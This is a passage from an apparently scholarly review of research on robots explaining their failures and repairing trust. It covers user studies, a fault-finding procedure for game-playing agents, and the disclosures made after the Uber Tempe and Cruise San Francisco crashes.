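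An earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), reported that explanations with context worked better for remedies than both no explanation and explanations that named only the action. The later study did not report the advantage over action-only explanations, so the evidence for including context is stronger for diagnosis than for repair.

The gain in diagnosis is not very surprising, because an explanation that the object is hidden almost states the diagnosis. Choosing a remedy is a better test, since participants must work out for themselves that someone should move whatever is in the way. The task was still simple, because each failure had one cause and one remedy, and every scripted explanation was true.

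When the researchers had a neural network write the explanations, some were wrong. They trained the network on 60 simulated failures in the kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office. On average, it produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time. Some of its mistakes could mislead a helper. It sometimes said an object was too far away when the cause was an error in the robot's controller, which might lead someone to move the object unnecessarily.

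A second study, with 41 participants, compared these generated explanations with scripted ones and with none. Generated explanations improved diagnosis compared with no explanation (p = 0.0005). For remedies, scripted explanations brought a significant improvement (p = 0.038), while the improvement from generated ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds, and so conclude that the generated explanations were just as effective. With only 12 to 15 people in a group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also chose the best of ten trained networks by its performance on the same 12 office failures that participants later saw, so the chosen network might make more mistakes in a new setting.

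*User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) adapted these types of explanation for a physical robot. Participants gave a Baxter robot 16 objects to put on a shelf, and it failed with nine of them. The failures recurred over four rounds, so the researchers could also vary whether the explanations stayed the same or became shorter. The paper describes the design and leaves the comparison of explanations to later work. In every spoken version, the robot also asked for the help it needed, for instance by telling the participant to hand it the object. Such requests are sensible in a real kitchen, but they meant that a participant could help the robot complete the task without understanding what had gone wrong.

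### After-Action Review for AI

In the experiments described so far, the researchers told participants what caused the faults. *After-Action Review for AI* (AAR/AI) is a procedure for people who have to find a system's faults themselves. The US Army devised the original after-action review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader takes the group through what should have happened, what did happen, why, and how to improve. Medical teams, transport services and fire-fighters have adapted it, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies found a moderate benefit overall.

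Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, turned this group discussion into a way for one person, the assessor, to judge a piece of software. They tried it on an agent that had learned to play a custom version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the rules of the evaluation and the situation.
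2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor predicts what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. She watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. She gives her own account of why it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting. Only then does she see the agent's explanation.
6. She considers whether she would let the agent make these decisions for her, and what she would change.
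7. At the end of the session, she reviews what she has learned overall.

Dodge and colleagues repeated steps 3 to 6 every three rounds. The order of these steps seems well chosen, because the assessor makes a prediction and gives her own account before she sees the agent's explanation. She is therefore more likely to notice a contradiction than someone who reads the explanation first.

Dodge and colleagues carried out two qualitative studies. Participants reported that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. The second study also compared two kinds of explanation. One showed only the values the agent had calculated for its possible actions. The other also showed part of the agent's search tree, including the situations it expected each action to lead to. Participants with the search tree could check those expectations against the game and show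 that some were false, whereas the values alone gave participants nothing comparable to check.

These studies could not show whether people did better with the procedure than without it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. (This is Roli Khanna, not the Parag Khanna of the Baxter study.) The participants knew this type of game, and all could watch the replay and see a full explanation of the agent's reasoning. Only some used AAR/AI, so the experiment tested the procedure, not the explanation.

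Khanna and colleagues distinguish a *failure*, a visible decision that the user considers inadequate, from a *fault*, the erroneous reasoning behind it. When asked to locate faults, participants who used AAR/AI found significantly more than those who did not, and more of what they reported was correct. They did better on every fault in the test and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given fault.

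This is good evidence that an explanation may not be enough on its own. Both groups could see the agent's reasoning, but one was much better at finding what was wrong with it. Khanna and colleagues suggest that users who receive an explanation without a procedure have to invent their own way of examining it.

The sixfold increase is relative, so its practical value depends on how many faults people find unaided. Part of the gain may come from repeated prompting, which makes people look longer and more critically, rather than from these particular steps. Most importantly, the assessor can find only faults that are visible in the agent's explanation. For example, a warehouse robot with a damaged scanner may produce a sensible plan from a false reading, and its reasoning would not reveal the damage.

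The research team behind AAR/AI has since extended it. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added visual tools so that people could use it on agents in more complex environments. In *How Far Are We?* (2023), students learning software engineering used an adapted version to assess the faults of generative AI. That study also examined why the faults occurred and how they affected the students. It used AAR/AI as an established method and did not retest whether the procedure helps people find more faults.

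### Why better diagnosis need not mean better reliance or higher trust

Das and colleagues measured whether people could identify a cause and a remedy, not whether they trusted the robot. Trust could reasonably have fallen. A homeowner who learns that the carton was out of reach can better help the robot, but she should also expect it to fail with other distant objects.

Finding faults can also lead to worse reliance. Suppose an assessor uses AAR/AI and finds ten flaws in a game-playing agent. She may refuse to let it decide anything, even if she would play worse herself. The danger seems real, given the participants who backed their own judgement against a far more accurate aid. She can't tell from her list of flaws how often the situations that expose them arise, or how well she would handle those situations. AAR/AI partly addresses this. In their first study, Dodge and colleagues asked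 participants whether they would allow the agent to make a particular category of decision, which encourages trust that varies with the situation. But participants only said what they would do, and a test of reliance would have to give them the choice while the game was running.

In the 2003 soldier studies, trust and reliance rose together, including when they shouldn't have. So people's reliance can match the trust they report even when neither is appropriate. Reliance can also stay the same when it should change. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in which one subsystem failed periodically under both manual and automatic control. According to the army report by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rarely changed their choice of control during a session, even after a failure.

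An experiment could measure these outcomes together by using the soldier task with some aids that are better than the participants and some that are worse. Some participants would learn the true cause of the aid's errors, others how its accuracy compares with their own, and others both. Everyone would then decide on each slide whether to follow the aid. The researchers would record participants' predictions of where the aid would fail, their trust in it, and how many of their final answers were correct. If people who knew the cause got more slides right, the explanation would have helped them, even if they trusted the aid less.

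## Experiments in which a robot explains its own failure

Das and colleagues tested whether an explanation of a robot's failure helped people find the fault. In most trust-repair experiments, researchers instead ask participants how much they trust a robot after it fails and then offers an apology, explanation, promise or denial.

In their 2025 meta-analysis *Repairing Trust in Robots?*, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 of these experiments, with 3,763 participants. They compared the repair strategies with no repair, to separate the effect of an apology, for example, from trust that would have returned anyway once the robot was working again.

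Apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies, but the overall effect was small. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, quotes Esterwood as calling it statistically significant but "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The abstract gives no figure, but psychologists commonly call an effect small if it is about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, a random participant who heard a repair message would have about a 56% chance of trusting the robot more than a random participant who heard none, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

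A strategy can rank above the alternatives and still achieve little. The experiments have also produced conflicting results. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. Pooling such results gives a small average effect even if apologies work well in some circumstances.

Suppose an explanation raises trust by 1 point on a seven-point scale when the cause of the failure has passed, and lowers it by 0.8 when the cause will persist. With equal numbers of each case, the average gain is 0.1. The explanation has worked well in both cases, since trust should fall when the cause will persist, but averaging counts that fall as a failed repair. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that talking does little to restore trust, and does not show whether the explanations helped people judge the robot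 better.

### An error or a choice

The cause a robot gives for its failure can affect some grounds for trust and not others. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) simulated a military mission in a computer task. A partner, either a virtual human or a robot, led the way and warned the participant of danger. After the pair ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. The researchers repeatedly measured how participants perceived the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity during the task.

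The first explanation repaired all three, while the second repaired only ability. Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robotic partners, although earlier research had suggested that people judge errors more harshly in robots and bad intentions more harshly in people.

The explanation that repaired more trust was the less informative one. A participant who hears "I chose the risk" can predict that the robot will take similar risks whenever speed matters, but "I failed to detect it" doesn't help her predict when the robot will miss another threat. A soldier who still thinks the robot is competent, but doubts that it will put her safety first, has understood it correctly. Her lower score for benevolence therefore shows that her trust is well calibrated, even though the explanation failed to repair it.

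Makers therefore have an incentive to be vague. If a robot takes a risk because its developers prioritized speed, they would probably regain more trust by calling the outcome a detection error than by admitting this. Kox and colleagues point out that such choices reflect the developers' preferences, so the soldier also has a reason to trust the developers less.

Another experiment points to a similar incentive. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a participant's directions and then explained why. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors, as attribution theory would predict, and least when it admitted a failure of integrity.

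Experiments on robots' apparent motives are fairly new. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that research on robots had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence. According to Kox and colleagues, later experimenters often used robots that pursued money or broke promises to cooperate, which is unrealistically selfish for a machine. A robot that trades off one person's safety against the mission is easier to imagine, because somebody might program it to do so.

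A robot's appearance may also affect how people respond when it tries to repair trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment that compared a human-like robot with a machine-like one. Participants saw less integrity in the human-like robot after an apology, a denial or a promise, and less benevolence after a promise.

### Short and long explanations

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, varied how much detail a robot gave. Participants in their online task played a hospital worker who counted medicines while a fleet of robots offered to deliver them. For each of 60 deliveries, the participant either sent the robot on its own or steered it by remote control. A robot on its own succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave one of four messages:

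- **Short explanation:** it had mixed up the room numbers, or had needed to recharge early.
- **Long explanation:** a smudge on its cameras had confused its system, but a member of staff had cleaned the lens, so the mistake would not happen again. Another version blamed a new power-saving mode and said that a fix was under way.
- **Apology with a promise:** it was sorry and would make sure the mistake did not happen again.
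- **Denial:** it had not made a mistake. The room information was wrong, or nobody was there to take the delivery.

The researchers analysed the choices with a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as an unobserved state that is either high or low. The model estimates from the choices how likely people are to send the robot when their trust is high and when it is low, and how likely each event is to move them from one state to the other. The table gives the estimated probabilities of moving between states.

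| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology with promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The long explanation was the best of the four messages at rebuilding low trust, but it worked only one time in ten, about half as often as a single successful delivery. It was worse than the short explanation at preserving trust that was already high.

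The long explanation's advantage may not come from its extra detail. It also told participants that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it, and Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that this news reassured people. To separate the effect of detail from that of the news, they would have needed a long explanation that didn't mention a fix and a short one that did. They also had no condition in which the robot failed and gave no message, so they could not test whether any of the messages was better than silence.

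The estimates are based on 960 choices by 16 people, after the researchers excluded three others who did not seem to take the task seriously. Even if the 16 had sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times for each message if the four messages were equally common. Many of those failures would have happened while trust was high, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.04 may depend on a handful of events. The estimates also come without margins of error.

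The scoring raises a bigger doubt about what "repair" means here. Participants earned 50 points when a robot succeeded on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. At a success rate of 75%, sending the robot on its own earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. The researchers told participants to maximise their score, and the best way to do that was to steer every time. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it to earn as much as steering.

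Judged by points alone, high trust was therefore misplaced in this task, though steering took more effort. By the model's estimates, people with high trust sent the robot on 91% of deliveries to several rooms, and people with low trust on 46%. An explanation that raised someone's trust from low to high would lower their score by about 8 points on each such delivery.

Being told about a repair was also of no use to participants. The success rate stayed at 75%, and each delivery involved a robot with a different name, so participants could not check whether the robot with the clean lens did better.

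### Denial

In the hospital task, denial preserved high trust better than any other message but did not raise low trust. A company that cared only about trust would therefore have its robots give long explanations to people whose trust was low before the failure and denials to people whose trust was high. If *h* is the chance that trust was high before the failure, the chance that it is high afterwards is 0.74*h* + 0.10(1 − *h*) with a long explanation and 0.88*h* with a denial. Denial is better when *h* is above about 0.42.

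Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial unless the robot was not at fault, in which case they compare it to a coworker explaining that a mistake was not his. This seems right, and it shows that the four strategies can overlap. "Nobody was there to take the delivery" is a denial, but if it is true, it is also an accurate explanation of the failure.

Other researchers disagree about how well denial works. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that it was consistently the least effective strategy after repeated failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing robot failures, reviews experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), however, denial worked, as did justifying the mistake and promising to do better. Kox and colleagues also found conflicting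 results on whether denial suits failures of integrity better than failures of ability.

One possible reason is that some participants can see that the denial is false. In the simulated warehouse that Esterwood and Robert have used, a robot hands over boxes and the participant checks each serial number against a monitor. A participant who sees the wrong number has little reason to believe a robot that claims to have picked the right box. In the hospital task, participants learned of each failure from an administrator's report and could not check the room information. If this is the reason, denial works best on people who cannot check it, and most people who read a company's incomplete account of a crash cannot check that account either.

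### When the robot speaks

In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's evacuation experiment, apologies and promises worked only when the robot delayed them until it next asked people to trust it. Webb and colleagues cite this experiment to support explaining a failure while it is happening, but it seems to better support speaking just before the next decision.

A well-timed message is not always desirable, though. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, note that people in evacuation studies have sometimes followed unreliable robots under pressure. If the robot really is a bad guide, it should not win back trust with an apology, especially just before people have to escape.

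Webb and colleagues tested an explanation given during the failure. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, and some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds because, unknown to the player, it was getting a bystander out of the building. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the other half that it could not come until it had helped someone evacuate. The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

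| Mean trust rating | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to limit the initial loss of trust, which was sharp in both groups. By the end, players who heard the explanation had regained about 98% of the trust they had lost, and the others about 51%. The researchers suggest that players first reacted emotionally to the refusal and later made a more considered judgement.

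This is some of the better evidence that explanations can restore trust, because the reason was true and the robot's decision was defensible. In Tolmeijer's terms, the refusal was an expectation failure. A player who knew the reason could see that the refusal was weak evidence of how the robot would behave when nobody was in danger, so she had good grounds to trust it again.

But the evidence has weaknesses. "I'm busy" is a curt reply, so its rudeness may explain part of the gap between the groups. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, also shows much less benefit. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to be much evidence that the explanation helped. Answers to two individual questions fit the researchers' account better.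 Ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose among players who heard the explanation and fell among the others.

Both groups received their message at the same moment, so the experiment shows how trust develops after a message, but not when a robot should give one. To test timing, the researchers would have to compare the same explanation given during the refusal, straight after it and just before the next call for help. The robot also resumed helping after 30 seconds, which may have given players a reason to believe the explanation.

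### Repeated failures

An explanation that repairs trust after one failure may not do so after another. Esterwood and Robert tested this in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), with 240 participants and a robot co-worker that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), none of these strategies had fully repaired trustworthiness by the third mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that the shortfall was in perceived ability and integrity, and that apologies, explanations and promises performed about equally well.

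That last result counts against Pak and Rovira's prediction that informative explanations should become more effective with repetition and apologies less effective. They could reply, as they did about self-driving cars, that the explanations may have contained too little detail. The experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it cannot show whether explanations worked after the first mistake and had stopped working by the third. Another possible explanation, raised by Webb and colleagues, is that trust had no time to recover before the next failure.

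Participants may have been right not to return to full trust, since three mistakes in a short task are fairly good evidence that a robot is unreliable. An explanation could justify full trust only if it showed that the mistakes had a common cause that had since gone away.

*WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler messages. The hospital robot's long explanation ended with a promise that the mistake would not happen again. If a real robot made that promise and then went to the wrong room with a clean lens, the operator would doubt both its navigation and its next explanation.

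Compensating people for a failure may work better than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment with repeated failures in which compensation was the most effective strategy. It raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced discomfort. Compensation makes up for some of the harm but gives the operator no information about the next failure, so her greater willingness to work with the robot may or may not be wise.

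*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) studied sequences of failures and found that participants consistently gave higher ratings to robots that showed full or even partial awareness of a failure, especially after failures of grasping and planning. This preference makes practical sense, because a robot that detects its own failure can stop or call for help without somebody having to watch it.

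### Recovery without words

Trust may return without any message if a robot starts working again. An experiment by Naderi and colleagues suggests why success might do more than an apology. Thirty people in a laboratory worked with a four-legged robot that delivered bricks in one task and counted them in another, both modelled on construction work. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their answers about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. This is reasonable, because an apology shows that a robot can communicate but doesn't show that it can do the task.

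The betting experiment in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* included no apology. The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted the rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin.

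When the first video ended in failure, scores fell by 1.64 on average. When it ended in success, they rose by 1.12, and an earlier failure in the same video made no detectable difference. After everyone had watched two more successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still gave lower scores, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for the rest.

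This pattern seems sensible. If an observer starts out thinking that every success rate is equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures she should estimate the robot's chance of succeeding on the next attempt as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). After one failure this is one third, so she should bet on the coin. After two more successes it is three fifths, so she should bet on the robot. After three successes and no failures, it would be four fifths. Most participants ended up making the better bet, though an average confidence of 3.88 out of 5 seems high for a robot that had failed one time in three.

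The researchers did not test spoken messages, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have closed the remaining gap. They also warn that the robot's reputation is unlikely to survive repeated failures. Of the participants who saw the robot throw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, 42% thought it had succeeded. Confidence that remains high because people missed the mistake is not calibrated, and an explanation could have helped here by lowering it.

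Recovery by action may also have contributed to a result that seems to favour explanations. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) described household conflicts to 162 people online. In one story, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household is having the counter painted and has told the robot to keep it clear, so the robot puts the groceries on the table. Lee and colleagues call this alternative action a "repair", meaning repair of the plan rather than of trust. Participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot repaired its plan and explained itself.

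Each participant judged four versions of a story. In the first, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it took the alternative action and gave one of three explanations: the type of conflict, the reasoning behind the conflict, or the reasoning behind both the conflict and the repair. The table shows which combinations the experiment covered.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
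|---|---|---|
| **Robot does nothing** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Robot takes alternative action** | Not tested | Tested in three versions |

People may therefore have trusted the other robot more than the inactive one because it explained itself, or because the groceries were off the floor. The bettors quickly forgave a robot that finished its task, so the second reason could account for much of the gain in trust. The three versions with explanations can be compared fairly, since the robot acted in all of them, but that comparison measures only the value of a fuller explanation over a shorter one.

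In a second study, in which 24 people met a physical robot, the best approach depended on the risk. Lee and colleagues identified safety, privacy and complexity as reasons for a robot to adapt what it does and how it explains itself. A robot can move groceries to the table first and explain later with little risk, but it would be unwise to do the same when asked to bring somebody's medicine.

### Staged failures, short tasks and small stakes

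In most of these experiments, the robot's explanation did not describe a real fault. The hospital robot failed with a fixed probability, not because of a smudge on its cameras. In the betting videos, a person operated the robot arm by remote control and made it fail on purpose. Staging failures lets researchers control what each participant sees, but if a failure has no real cause, nobody can use the explanation to predict the next one. These experiments can therefore test whether an explanation is persuasive, but not whether an accurate explanation leads to better decisions than a plausible false one.

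The tasks were also short, about 20 minutes for the firefighting game and about an hour for the hospital task. A warehouse worker who uses the same robot for months will find out whether the technician fixed the scanner and whether the robot's explanations have generally been right. She may then trust or distrust the explanations separately from the robot. Someone who spends an hour with a series of different robots has no chance to do so.

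People also cannot intervene in a video or a written story. The paper on the betting experiment notes that someone who saw a real robot pick up a stapler might stop it, and so never see it correct its mistake. It is also unclear how far results from a screen apply to a robot in the same room. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, describe a dispute over how much a robot's physical presence matters. Online studies are still attractive because they are cheap and can recruit hundreds of people. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan another online study, in which a simulated warehouse robot will make a minor or serious error and then apologise with or without a joke.

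Their participants will report their trust and whether they would use the robot again. Such reports can differ from behaviour. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, participants trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more during a game than one with a default robot voice, but reported the opposite in questionnaires. The two measures agreed better in the hospital task, where estimates of trust based on people's choices rose with the trust they reported after each delivery.

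Even in the experiments that measured behaviour, participants lost only a few points or $2 for a wrong decision. A passenger deciding whether to get back into an automated vehicle after a crash has far more to lose, and may want much better evidence than the vehicle's own explanation of what went wrong.

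## Three road-vehicle failures and what was disclosed about them

Investigators can usually explain a crash far better than the vehicle could, because they have its sensor logs, the company's records and witness accounts. But their findings take months, and until then the public hears mostly from police, reporters and the company. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each been through this in the United States, with very different results.

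### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, conducted a no-blame investigation. It does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The table uses the detection timeline from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

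| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
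| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had picked her up in time, but two features of the software kept it from predicting her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, which showed that she was moving across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

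When the software finally predicted a collision, it held back braking for one second without alerting Vasquez. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of that second, the system could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and its designers had ruled out braking hard just to make an impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably have achieved little. Uber also limited the increase in deceleration to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted. The failure to predict her path mattered far more, because it used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds available.

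Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Assuming that the Volvo's sensors worked ideally, its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

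Records show that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down towards it 23 times, and she last looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Her inattention was misuse, but it was predictable. Investigators attributed it to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. Uber had ways to counter complacency but used them poorly. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though their checks between April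 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber's testing division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Most of this took a long time to reach the public. Within days, television stations and websites were showing clips from the car's cameras, one of Vasquez glancing down and one of the dark road ahead. NTSB investigators visited the site at night and found it much better lit than it looked on one of the car's forward-facing cameras. Viewers of such footage could easily have thought no driver would have seen Herzberg in time. Two months later, NTSB said in its preliminary findings that the car had detected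 her but had not slowed, as KQED's *Safety Agency* reported. The detailed findings did not come out until November 2019, when KPBS (2019) reported that the system had not recognised her as a jaywalking pedestrian.

Uber and Arizona officials acted before these findings came out. Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension there a week later. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family. After internal and external reviews, it resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then, the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, took jaywalking into account and no longer held back emergency braking. Volvo's safety systems stayed on. Uber had also set up a safety department, and a new camera system alerted supervisors when a driver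 looked away for several seconds.

According to Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. This is reasonable evidence that the company had fixed this fault. But the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so it is much weaker evidence of how the car would handle other unusual encounters with pedestrians.

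### The moral crumple zone

In the earliest official comment on blame, Tempe's chief of police told a reporter that "the Uber would likely not be at fault in this accident", and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes this remark to illustrate a wider tendency to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even though that person had limited control over it. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

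Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines there blamed the operators, although the control room had no direct gauge for a water level that they needed to know and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with its filters. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, American news reports likewise emphasised the pilots' confusion over the frozen speed sensors that had started it. (Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the part.)

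Elish expects this kind of blame to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced them to software, and people blamed the manufacturer. The comparison can't show that this timing kept the blame off the technicians, because, as she points out, they also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. If timing did make the difference, disclosing technical causes early could protect operators from unfair blame.

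The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, because she could have braked if she had been watching the road. Elish, writing before NTSB's final report, allowed that Vasquez might have been looking at the touchscreen for monitoring the car, but logs later showed that Vasquez had not been using it. On the other hand, decades of research had found that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation, and only Uber could have brought back the second operator, checked the recordings or left Volvo's automatic braking on.

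The idea fits the legal outcome much better. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 the prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. NTSB published its criticism of Uber's safety culture eight months later. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* dates Vasquez's negligent homicide charge to September 2020. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A no-blame investigation can find many parties responsible, as NTSB's did, without affecting whom the courts hold responsible.

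### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise said the dragging happened because the system mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, and so moved the car forward, out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a side scrape, but the vehicle failed to recognise that somebody was underneath. Cruise called the taxi's initial impact unavoidable. Even if it was, a driver who had just hit someone would know not to move the car until she had found out where the person was.

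Many people remember the case more for what Cruise told the authorities than for the driving. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the authorities were told, and Cruise (2024) released the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, and that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, had heard of it before that day's meetings.

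Cruise had a 45-second video of the whole event. Its staff planned to play it to officials, let the "video speak for itself", and answer any questions. The table shows what each audience received. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had issued Cruise's driverless permit, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

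| Audience | What it learned from Cruise at first | What is disputed or came later |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that stopped just before the taxi hit the pedestrian | Cruise's leaders admit that they never told the media about the dragging |
| NHTSA | A briefing that did not mention the dragging | Cruise's staff say that the agency received the full video within hours |
| DMV | A briefing that did not mention the dragging | Cruise's staff say they played the full video; the DMV says it saw only part and learned of the dragging from another agency |
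| CPUC | A telephone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise's staff say that the agency declined an offer to see the video |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video and, according to Cruise's staff, a full discussion of the dragging | |

In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. The plan would have been weak even with a good connection because, according to Honig and Oron-Gilad's model of warnings, people have to notice a message before they can understand it. Cruise's staff knew the most important fact in the video and could easily have said it aloud, but they left officials to spot it for themselves.

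Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. They made sure everyone heard about the Nissan, which explained the first impact but not the dragging. The experiments on robots that blame outside factors showed why this approach is tempting, but here it left regulators with a false picture of how the taxi behaved after a crash, which they needed to know to judge the rest of the fleet.

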